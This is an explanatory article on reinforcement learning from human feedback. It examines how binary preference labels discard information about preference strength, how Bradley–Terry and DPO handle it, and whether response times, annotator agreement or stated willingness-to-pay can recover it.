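# What binary preference labels lose in RLHF, and whether response times or annotator agreement can recover it

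## Preference labels, reward models and three meanings of preference strength

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities such as tact or clarity, which people recognize but nobody can write down as a formula. Usually, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

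The annotator's pick is a binary label, which records which response won but not by how much. A slight preference and a strong one therefore produce the same entry in the dataset. Yet the reward model gives scores on a continuous scale, and the last stage of training uses the sizes of those scores, which no single label provides. Some researchers hope to recover the missing strength from inexpensive by-products of annotation, such as how long a person took to answer or whether several people agreed. Whether this can work depends first on what "strength" means, and people use the word for at least three different things.

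### From a pair of responses to a changed language model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the system's behavior, each a second or two long, and could prefer one, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. The researchers recorded a preference as a weight of 1 on the chosen clip and 0 on the other, recorded a tie as 0.5 on each, and dropped the pairs that the person could not compare. This format had no way to record that one clip was much better than the other. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

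OpenAI's InstructGPT turned the idea into the standard recipe for language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, written by hired labelers, of how to answer. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labelers ranked several of the model's outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which output a labeler would prefer.
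3. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the language model to raise its reward-model score on 31,000 prompts.

A ranking in the second step is a set of binary labels, one for each pair of responses, that show which response in the pair ranked higher. Ranking four responses gives six labels, and ranking nine gives thirty-six.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning, in which the model learns the question-and-answer format from examples, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference data is mainly used for tasks without checkable answers. The labels do not always come from people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also lists AI feedback and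 automatic task verifiers as sources. Human response times exist only for labels that people provided.

The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and a response into a single number. To train it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person chooses A is

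$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

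Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of the log loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it instead scores the chosen response 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Each training step pushes the gap in favor of the chosen response, and the push is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being preferred, which is 12% in the first case and 88% in the second. The label therefore determines the direction of the push, but its size depends on the model's current scores. The formula has no target gap, so for any single pair, a wider gap in the right direction always lowers the loss.

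In the final stage the developers look for a language model π that earns a high average score without straying too far from the model π_ref they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here x is a prompt, y a response, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) a measure of how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the old one. The constant β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to this problem, in which the new probability of a response is its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. With β at 1, a lead of 1 point multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a lead of 3 points by about 20. Only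 the gaps between rewards matter, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would change nothing. The size of these gaps strongly affects the new model, but no annotator reported it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly with the same log loss. It replaces the reward model's score with β times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the original model. DPO learns from the same pairs of chosen and rejected responses, so it lacks the same information about preference strength.

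### Ordinal and cardinal information

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices are ordinal information, which gives only the order of the options, so they don't show which preference is stronger. Suppose the person would pay fifty cents to swap an orange for an apple, and five cents to swap grapes for a banana. These amounts are cardinal information, which also gives the relative sizes of the differences. By this measure, the first preference is ten times as strong as the second. A grocer who can grant only one of the swaps has no basis for choosing between them from the ordinal information alone.

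Numeric ratings aren't automatically cardinal. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that on a five-point scale, a rating of 5 is not five times as good as a rating of 1. They favor money because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, under their stated assumption that each extra dollar is worth the same to the person. Still, a graded rating contains more information than a binary choice, and many annotators already give one. Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales that run from one response being much better to the other being much better, and reports that developers most commonly reduce these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This discards the information about preference strength that the annotators supplied.

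The Bradley–Terry model turns ordinal labels into scores with cardinal gaps by assuming a fixed relation between the size of the gap between two responses' scores and how often one is chosen over the other. When this inference succeeds is a separate statistical question. The assumption also makes it easy to confuse different meanings of preference strength.

### Three things people call strength

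In its usual technical sense, preference strength is the utility gap, the difference between the values a person places on the two responses. Kaufmann and colleagues define it this way. Nobody observes this gap directly, and everything an annotator does is at best evidence about it.

"Strength" can also mean consistency. If someone saw the same pair a hundred times, with her memory of it wiped after each answer, and picked A ninety-eight times, her preference would be strong in this sense. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the utility gap equals log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of choosing A, so the gap is the rate of consistency expressed on another scale.

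For people this is an assumption, and probably not a very accurate one. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it gives a simple loss. One known departure from the model is that people make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human error does not fall to zero as the difference in reward grows. This caps the predicted rate of choosing the better option at 95%. Doubling the reward difference from 4 to 8 raises the rate only from about 93% to 95%, so beyond a certain point a stronger preference makes choices barely more consistent.

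The third sense is practical importance, meaning how much the difference between two responses affects whoever relies on the answer. An annotator may choose consistently, and even feel strongly about her choice, when the difference has very little effect on that person.

An example from Whitfill and Slocum separates the three meanings. In one comparison, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators might reject the faulty response nearly 100% of the time in both cases. Consistency would then be the same, and a Bradley–Terry model, which uses only choice frequencies, would assign both improvements the same reward gap. But the medical correction has far greater practical importance. The utility gap depends on the annotator. One who pictures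 a patient following the advice will value the medical correction far more, while one working down a checklist of errors may value the two fixes about equally.

When two responses differ only by a trivial typo, a person chooses the correctly spelled one almost every time, because the other response has no advantage to offset the error. Consistency therefore reflects how easily a person can tell two responses apart as well as how much she cares about the difference.

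In principle, Bradley–Terry could separate the typo from the dangerous advice even if people rejected both nearly 100% of the time, as long as the exact rates differed. A choice rate of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 and a rate of 99.99% to a gap of 9.2, so if people rejected the typo 99% of the time and the dangerous advice 99.99% of the time, the second gap would be twice as large. But telling those rates apart would take hundreds of repeated judgments of the same pair, from annotators who almost never click the wrong button. Whitfill and Slocum note that real preference datasets typically contain a single comparison of any given pair.

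The medical case can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose the error is subtle, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose, and the answer is otherwise polished. Annotators who miss the error will choose on style and may split evenly. Consistency is then low and the perceived gap is close to zero, though the practical importance is as great as before. No signal drawn from the annotators' behavior, not even a perfect measure of how strongly they felt, can recover that importance, because they never noticed the error.

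Whitfill and Slocum would not separate the utility gap from importance in quite this way. They start with the model developer's preferences over whole models and derive preferences between individual responses from those. Under that definition, the value of a response already includes how much its prompt matters, so the two senses merge. The definition is coherent and may well be the better one for deciding what to train toward. But a hired annotator's behavior doesn't necessarily measure the developer's values, so it helps to keep the senses separate when asking what a measurement has captured.

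### The candidate signals

Researchers cannot observe the utility gap, so they use measurements called strength proxies in its place. Three recur in work on reward models.

- **Stated strength** is the annotator's own report, such as "slightly better" or "much better".
- **Response time** is the time between the display of a comparison and the recorded answer, and a quick answer may be a sign of a strong preference if, as the drift-diffusion model of choice supposes, people gather evidence until they have enough to decide.
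- **Annotator agreement** is the degree to which several people who judge the same pair choose the same response.

Asking annotators to state the strength of their preferences takes extra effort, while Kaufmann and colleagues warn that response times and agreement are often noisy and confounded by other factors. Even a clean signal doesn't show whether it measures the utility gap, the consistency of the choice or its practical importance. For example, we would expect a fast, unanimous verdict on both the dangerous medical advice and the typo, even though they differ in practical importance.

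## What a single choice reveals about the size of a preference

Developers would not need response times or annotator agreement if they could infer the strength of each preference from choices alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they can do this if people judge the same pair many times. Preference datasets rarely contain such repeats, so a reward model has to infer the strength of a preference from choices about other pairs. This works better than one might expect, but it works poorly when preferences are strong or when the noise in choices varies.

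### From choice rates to gaps

Under Bradley–Terry, the utility gap between A and B is the log odds of choosing A, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of choosing A. If A wins 75 of 100 judgments, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is 1.10. If it wins 95, the odds are 19 to 1 and the gap is 2.94. If it wins 99, the gap is 4.60. Moving from 95% to 99% therefore adds more to the gap (1.65) than moving from 50% to 75% (1.10).

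Repeated choices reveal the size of a preference only if the annotator is inconsistent. Someone who never wavered would pick A 100 times out of 100 whether the gap was tiny or enormous. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this for agents that act over time, by working out which reward functions would still fit the data after unlimited comparisons. If the annotator's errors follow the logistic curve at a known noise level, the comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen. If the annotator never errs, the comparisons can't determine the scale of the rewards, and in some environments they can't rule out any transformation that preserves the rewards' order and keeps zero at zero.

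Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing every pair compared many times. Preference data for language models usually doesn't include repeated comparisons of every pair.

### One pair, one label

If A wins k out of n judgments, the best-fitting gap is log(k/(n−k)). If A wins the only judgment, the gap is log(1/0), which is infinite. The training loss on that judgment keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10.

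A single choice of A over B is weak evidence that the annotator strongly prefers A. An annotator with no preference would pick A half the time, and one with an infinitely strong preference would pick it every time. The infinite preference fits the label best, but it makes the choice only twice as likely as indifference does. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 10 makes the choice less than 1% more likely than a gap of 5 does.

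Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, expect practical preference datasets to have one label per pair, or at most a few. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward-modeling datasets with public leaderboards that rank whole language models. One leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or over 26,000 matches per model. A reward-modeling dataset with N responses often has only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears once. Estimating a separate score for every response would take on the order of N log N comparisons. For 100,000 responses, that is roughly a million comparisons, while such a dataset would have only 50,000.

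Rankings like those in InstructGPT don't reveal the size of a preference either. A single ranking gives only one verdict per pair, and those verdicts are always consistent with each other, so there is no choice rate from which to estimate the size.

Fisch and colleagues worked out the consequences for DPO in a simple setting, where no response appears in two pairs and each response has its own adjustable parameter. At the optimum, the ratio of each chosen response's probability to its rejected partner's is infinitely larger than in the original model. The constant β, which is meant to keep the model near its starting point, only slows the drift. The chosen responses need only keep some probability while the rejected ones fall to zero, so most of the probability can move to responses that appear nowhere in the training data. Real training runs stop before the ratio becomes infinite, but in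 this setting its size depends on when they stop, not on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response.

One remedy is to give the gap a finite target. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes identity preference optimization (IPO), a method by Azar and colleagues that replaces the log loss with a squared error. This error is smallest when training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by exactly 1/(2β). The survey reports that in a small simulated choice problem, DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. But 1/(2β) is the same for every pair, so IPO keeps the gaps from growing without limit but doesn't learn which ones should be large.

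### What happens to ties

Unlike a single win, which gives an infinite estimate of the gap, a single tie gives an estimate of zero. Christiano and colleagues gave each outcome half the weight in a tie, so the loss is the average of the losses for a win by A and a win by B, which is lowest when the gap is zero.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the typical language-model preference dataset as a list of triplets, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. A triplet cannot record that an annotator found the two responses equally good, so either the developer makes her pick one or the pair is left out of the dataset.

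Dropping ties can distort the gap considerably. Suppose 100 people judge a pair, and 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 see no difference. Without the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining judgments, which gives a gap of 1.10. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A 60% and a gap of 0.41. Dropping the ties therefore gives this pair the same gap as one where 75 people preferred A and 25 preferred B.

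Forcing a choice would give a result near the lower figure if indifferent people picked at random. If they instead had a habit, such as taking whichever response they read first, it would look like a preference. Half-weights make sense only where annotators can answer "equally good" and "I can't tell" separately, since the two mean different things.

### How different pairs inform each other

So far each response has had a score that could vary independently of the others. In real reward models, one network computes every score from the text, so training on a choice between two responses also changes the scores of many others. Sun and colleagues compare this to sports, where analysts can rate a team that has hardly played from features such as its composition or funding.

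Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of responses, each from a different prompt and labeled once. The responses in each pair differ only in that one contains a factual error, and annotators chose the one without the error in 880 pairs. If an error lowers a response's score by the same number of points everywhere, the best estimate of that reduction is log(880/120), or 1.99, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of about 0.1. This estimate is quite precise even though no pair was judged twice.

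Suppose another 1,000 pairs differ only in clarity, and the clearer response wins 620 times. Clarity is then worth 0.49 points. The model now predicts choices it has never seen: a correct but unclear response should beat a clear but wrong one by 1.99 − 0.49 = 1.50 points, which means it should win 82% of the time. New choices can therefore test the recovered gaps. If the real rate turned out to be 60%, something in the model would be wrong.

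Sun and colleagues proved a result of this kind for neural networks. Given a fixed numerical representation of the text, a reasonably smooth true reward and enough comparisons, the learned reward gaps converge to the true ones. The scores are determined only up to an added constant, which is harmless. The theorem assumes logistic noise of constant size. If that size is unknown, all the gaps are off by a common factor. This is also harmless, because dividing both β and every reward by the same number, such as 5, leaves the trained language model unchanged.

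Binary labels have a strong defense. Even with one comparison per pair, a dataset in which thousands of pairs share the same features can be used to estimate how often people would choose each response. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this is impossible, but their argument holds only for a pair in isolation. Their proof that order alone cannot pick out the best model also applies to labels without noise, and noise makes the recovery possible.

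Pukdee and colleagues tested what training recovers when the assumptions hold and when they don't. They created an artificial setup with 16 prompts, 16 responses and true scores between −1 and 1, then trained a small network on simulated choices.

- When the choices followed Bradley–Terry, the typical error in the learned scores fell from 0.24 with 128 comparisons to 0.10 with about 131,000. The error in the predicted choice rates fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.8.
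- The researchers then altered the choice rates so that no set of scores could reproduce them, while keeping the closest Bradley–Terry fit the same. The learned scores approached that fit just as before, but with 131,000 comparisons the predicted choice rates were still off by 6.6 points.

In the altered world, more data made the scores more stable but did not make them describe the choices accurately. Even the favorable result needed a lot of repetition. The world contains only 1,920 distinct pairs, so the largest dataset covered each pair more than sixty times on average.

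Real choices can depart from the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model is appropriate when, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses could have come from two independent sources. A dataset violates that condition if each chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one.

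Sharing also depends on the comparisons covering the right differences. Pukdee and colleagues trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on general instruction-following. The two models trained mainly on safety comparisons picked the winner 74% and 75% of the time. Accuracy was 78% for the model trained on the SHP dataset and 82% for the one trained on data from the same collection as the test. These are respectable results from mostly unrepeated comparisons, but they measure only whether the model got the direction of each preference right, and the test labels came from an existing reward model rather than from people.

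### Large gaps leave few traces

Under Bradley–Terry, a larger gap produces a higher choice rate, but the curve flattens near 100%. Widening the gap by 0.1 raises the choice rate by 2.5 percentage points from an even choice, but by only 0.1 point from 99%. The slope of the curve at choice rate p is p(1−p), which is also the Fisher information in one label, a standard measure of how much an observation narrows down an estimate. With n labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n·p(1−p)).

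| Choice rate | Gap | Information per label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 64 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.19 | 85 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.048 | 337 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 1,616 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 160,000 |

With 100 labels it is easy to tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 1, since B should win about 50 times in the first case and 27 in the second. Telling a gap of 4 from a gap of 5 is much harder, because B should win about twice in the first case and once in the second, and chance could easily reverse those counts.

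Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that, for reward models that add up weighted features, estimation error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards. The table follows the same pattern. For large gaps, p(1−p) is close to $e^{-\text{gap}}$, so each extra point of gap multiplies the number of labels needed by about 2.7.

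Shared parameters also help because they let a model estimate a large gap as the sum of smaller ones. Suppose the true gap between responses A and B is 9.2 and the developer can collect 900 labels. If all 900 go to that one pair, there is a 91% chance that A wins every time and the estimate is infinite. If five responses of intermediate quality divide the gap into six equal steps, each with 150 labels, the response closer to A wins about 82% of the time at each step. Adding the six estimates gives an estimate of the full gap with a standard error of about 0.5. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses whose rewards are fairly close.

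The intermediate answers have to exist, however, and the dataset has to include them. A slightly clearer answer is easy to find, but it is less obvious what answer would fall between accurate medical advice and advice that could kill someone, and still sometimes be preferred to the accurate version. If annotators reject the dangerous advice in every comparison that includes it, the labels give a lower limit on the gap and very little else. The estimated size then depends on how the network extrapolates.

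Learning the order of responses can also conflict with learning the sizes of the preferences between them. Pukdee and colleagues found that their small network recovered the order more accurately when they spaced the true scores evenly, so that no two were very close. The difference was largest when data was scarce. Well-separated pairs help with the order because annotators rarely get them wrong, which is also why they contain so little information about size. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) makes the trade-off explicit in a method for choosing which pairs to annotate, which favors responses whose features differ a lot but whose outcome is still uncertain. These two properties tend to conflict.

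### When the noise varies

The standard formula hides the size of the noise by setting it to 1. Writing it out gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{s}\right),$$

where s is the noise level. A gap of 1 with noise 1 gives σ(1), or 73%. A gap of 5 with noise 5 also gives σ(1). No number of choices can separate the two cases, because they predict the same choice rate.

Suppose the first pair consists of two short poems and the second of two answers to a tax question. Annotators judge the poems consistently because they know what they like. They care much more about correct tax advice, but their judgments of it vary because it is hard to check. The reward model gives both improvements a gap of 1, even though one matters to annotators five times as much. It can even rank the two preferences in the wrong order. With a true gap of 1 and noise of 0.5, annotators choose the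 better response 88% of the time. With a gap of 4 and noise of 4, they choose it 73% of the time, so the weaker preference looks twice as strong.

Differences between people create the same problem. Sun and colleagues multiply the gap by a number representing the annotator's ability, which is the inverse of the noise level here. They calculate that if the values of responses followed a bell curve, with ability and spread both at 1, about 67% of labels would match the true order. Doubling either the ability or the spread raises this to 78%. Sawarni and colleagues get a similar product from a psychological model of choice, which multiplies the gap by the amount of evidence a person requires before deciding. A cautious person with a small gap can therefore choose as consistently as a hasty person with a large one.

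Knowing who gave each label helps only partly. Suppose two annotators judge many similar pairs, and one picks the more accurate response 88% of the time and the other 62%. Their log-odds are 1.99 and 0.49, a ratio of about four. A developer who gives each annotator a separate noise level could conclude that the second is four times as noisy, but this assumes that both care equally about accuracy. The second annotator would produce the same 62% rate by being just as careful as the first but caring a quarter as much about accuracy.

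Apparent noise in the labels may also be disagreement between annotators. Sun and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry can arise even if every annotator is consistent, as long as people's biases differ in the right way and the randomness comes from who receives the pair. A 75% choice rate could then mean that each person leans toward A, or that three-quarters of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. In the second case, suppose the majority prefers A by only 0.1 and the minority prefers B by 10. The average preference is then 2.4 in favor of B, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives 1.10 in favor of A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, attributes to Qin and colleagues a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify such a mixture of preferences, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three responses.

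Even if the noise is constant, assuming the wrong distribution for it can distort the estimated preference gap. If the noise is normal, a pair with a 99.99% choice rate has 5.5 times the gap of a pair at 75%, whereas Bradley–Terry, which assumes logistic noise, gives a ratio of 8.4. Occasional careless answers matter more. Bradley–Terry converts an observed choice rate of 94% to a gap of 2.75, but the gap is 4.49 if 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. These corrections are small near an even choice and grow quickly toward the extremes, where the labels already contain the least information.

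Whitfill and Slocum tried to check the recovered gaps against a measure that didn't come from choices. They asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, then trained one model on the choices and another on the amounts. On pairs that neither model had seen, the model trained on amounts had 56% lower squared error in predicting the amounts. This suggests that choices leave out much of what people report about the strength of their preferences, but the comparison favors the model trained on amounts because it learned to predict in the same units. The other model's gaps could be perfectly proportional to the amounts and still produce a large error if their scale was different.

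They also point out that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, and treat this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. That argument is weaker, because the model assumes logistic noise around the gap for each pair but nothing about how the gaps vary between pairs. A better test would check whether the choice-trained gaps rise in proportion to the amounts once both are on a common scale, and whether this still holds among pairs where nearly everyone chooses the same response.

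## How missing strength changes the trained model

Two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce very different language models, because the final stage of training uses the sizes of the gaps between scores. Errors in those sizes change how often the language model gives each answer to a prompt. They also change which prompts get better answers when training can't improve the answers to all of them.

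### The effect on a single prompt

With the usual penalty on moving away from the original model, training multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their reward scores and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1 and the original model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 90%. After training, the model answers correctly 23% of the time if the gap is 1, 69% if it is 3 and 94% if it is 5. All three gaps favor the correct answer, so a test that only checks which response scores higher would not distinguish them.

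If every gap is too small by the same factor, the developer can lower β to compensate. This doesn't help when some gaps are too small and others too large. Suppose one prompt asks for medical advice and another for a party invitation, and on each the original model gives the better of two responses half the time. The true gaps are 4 for the medical advice and 0.5 for the invitation, but the reward model has learned a gap of 2 for both. With β at 1, training gives these results:

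| Gaps used in training | Better medical answer | Better invitation | Gain in true reward | Movement from the original model (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0.5 (true) | 98% | 62% | 1.99 | 0.63 |
| 2 and 2 (learned) | 88% | 88% | 1.71 | 0.66 |

With the learned gaps, the model gives the worse medical answer 12% of the time instead of 2%. It gains 14% less true reward even though it moves slightly further from where it started, because half of that movement is on the invitation.

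### Gambles and trade-offs

A language model samples its responses, so choosing between two models means choosing between two distributions of responses. Suppose a prompt has an excellent, an adequate and a harmful response. One model always gives the adequate response. Another gives the excellent one 90% of the time and the harmful one 10% of the time. The second model is better only if the gap in value between adequate and harmful is less than nine times the gap between excellent and adequate. The ranking of the three responses doesn't determine whether this is true.

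Whitfill and Slocum formalize this using ideas from the economics of uncertainty. They treat prompts as possible states of the world and a language model as a gamble over responses in each state. If the developer's preferences over models satisfy four standard axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then there is a reward function such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher expected reward, summed over prompts.

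That reward function is unique, except that the developer can add a different constant to the rewards on each prompt and multiply all the rewards by the same positive number. The ratio of a reward gap on one prompt to a reward gap on another is therefore part of what the developer wants, but the order of responses within each prompt doesn't determine it.

### The impossibility theorem

From this, Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only ordinal labels can return the most preferred model for every set of models the developer could feasibly train and every preference the developer might have. The proof needs only two models and two prompts:

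1. Model 1 gives the better response to prompt X and model 2 gives the better response to prompt Y. They are otherwise identical, and the developer can train no other model.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on which response is better for each prompt. One cares more about X and prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about Y and prefers model 2.
3. Both developers would produce identical ordinal labels, however many they collected. The method must return the same model to both, so one of them gets the wrong model.

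If X is a medical question and Y a matter of spelling, the labels record one win for each model.

The argument is correct, but it covers the worst case and doesn't show how often ordinal training picks the wrong model or how much worse that model is. It also depends on a forced trade-off between the two prompts. If the developer could train a third model that gave the better response to both, the labels would be enough to identify it.

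Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run to show that real training involves trade-offs. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. This doesn't show that improving some examples required making others worse, since mislabeling or poor generalization could also raise the loss on some examples.

The theorem also assumes that each label correctly identifies the better response, so it does not rule out the Bradley–Terry defense that annotators' inconsistency reveals how much better one response is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum's objections to that defense are separate from the proof.

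### How far noisy choices help

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives a stronger result that also bounds the loss. It considers a model with a set of strategies, such as answering directly or double-checking each step, and a rule that assigns a strategy to each question. The rule can't tell every question apart, so many questions must share a strategy. Since the best ranking of strategies can differ from question to question, choosing a shared one is like choosing a winner from voters' ranked ballots. Even with unlimited, error-free rankings, any training method will sometimes fall short of the best achievable average utility by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

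One of their examples uses illustrative numbers to show how this happens. On the first two of three questions, a direct strategy is worth 1 and a careful one 0.9. On the third, the direct strategy is worth 0 and the careful one 0.8. A third strategy is worth 0 on the first two questions and 1 on the last. The careful strategy has the highest total, 2.6 against 2 for the direct one, but ranks first on none of the questions. Standard RLHF in this setting amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank, so it selects the direct strategy.

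Zhao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in reasoning models, which often backtrack to check their work even when they don't need to. For each of 50 questions, they generated two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. A simulated annotator is weak evidence about people, but a human would face the same difficulty. When both answers are correct, backtracking looks unnecessary, and the comparison doesn't show its value on harder questions.

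They answer the Bradley–Terry defense by arguing that the form of the noise matters even when the model fits perfectly. Suppose the probability of choosing A is $u_A/(u_A+u_B)$, where the u's are utilities. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give the same 75% choice rate as 0.09 and 0.03, so we can't tell from choices that one question matters ten times as much as the other. This is also a Bradley–Terry model, with scores equal to the logarithms of the utilities, so even if data follow Bradley–Terry exactly, we can't tell from them whether the learned scores are utilities or their logarithms. Zhao and colleagues prove that training can go badly wrong in the logarithmic case.

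*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when annotators' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting rewards depend on the distribution of responses the annotators compare. Two developers who show different responses to the same annotators could therefore train toward different reward gaps.

Disagreement between users causes a further loss. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1. With one choice from each of many users, no method can guarantee the best average utility. If users are consistent enough to choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, the best possible average utility can be about 2.5 times what any method delivers. Whitfill and Slocum set this problem aside because they optimize only for the developer's preferences.

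### Strong preferences make the inferred gaps fragile

Even if choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, small errors in near-certain choice rates can produce large errors in the inferred preferences between other pairs. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers a dataset in which people choose A over C 99% of the time and C over B 2% of the time, with no comparisons of A and B. Suppose two training runs learn slightly different rates for A over C, 99.99% and 98.01%. These rates correspond to reward gaps of 9.2 and 3.9. Since C trails B by 3.9, the inferred gap between A and B is 5.3 in the first run and almost 0 in the second.

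The first reward model therefore predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first, but its formula gives 99.5%.) If the developer then trains a language model on each with β set to 1, the first reward model multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by about 200, while the second leaves them unchanged.

Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether trained language models are this sensitive. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, one animal beat a second 99% of the time, and the rate at which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. No example compared the first animal with the third. Comparatively small changes in the second animal's win rate over the third moved the trained models' preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some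 of the large shifts happened where the theory didn't predict them, which the researchers tentatively attributed to the model's existing biases and to optimization difficulties, so the test supports the instability more strongly than the theory's explanation of it.

They conclude that developers must choose between modeling near-certain preferences faithfully, which makes predictions about other pairs unstable, and weakening those preferences to make the predictions more stable. They suggest that faithful modeling may suit a model used only to suppress unsafe behavior in a narrow domain, and weakening may suit general-purpose models. But weakening strong preferences discards some of the information the developer was trying to recover. Measuring the gap directly would avoid this particular amplification, because an error of half a point in the gap between A and C would change the gap between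 A and B by only half a point.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference by asking for willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get the better response rather than the worse one. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 judgments on response pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from a dataset released by Anthropic. The five labelers were either undergraduates or freelancers with labeling experience. They said that giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing a response.

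The amounts show how strongly labelers preferred one response to another. For example, one labeler put 6.34 on replacing a reply that was just a spreadsheet error message with a list of common data structures. A labeler put 0.13 on a more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family", where both responses had answered the question.

To train on these amounts, the researchers modified DPO into cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO). It uses a squared error that is smallest when training has raised the log-odds of the better response by w/β, where w is the stated amount. This is the exp(gap/β) rule with the amount in place of the gap. Identity preference optimization uses the same kind of error but sets the same target for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum prove that training a reward model on the amounts leads to the most preferred model if there is enough data to cover every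 prompt and response and the amounts equal the developer's true utility gaps.

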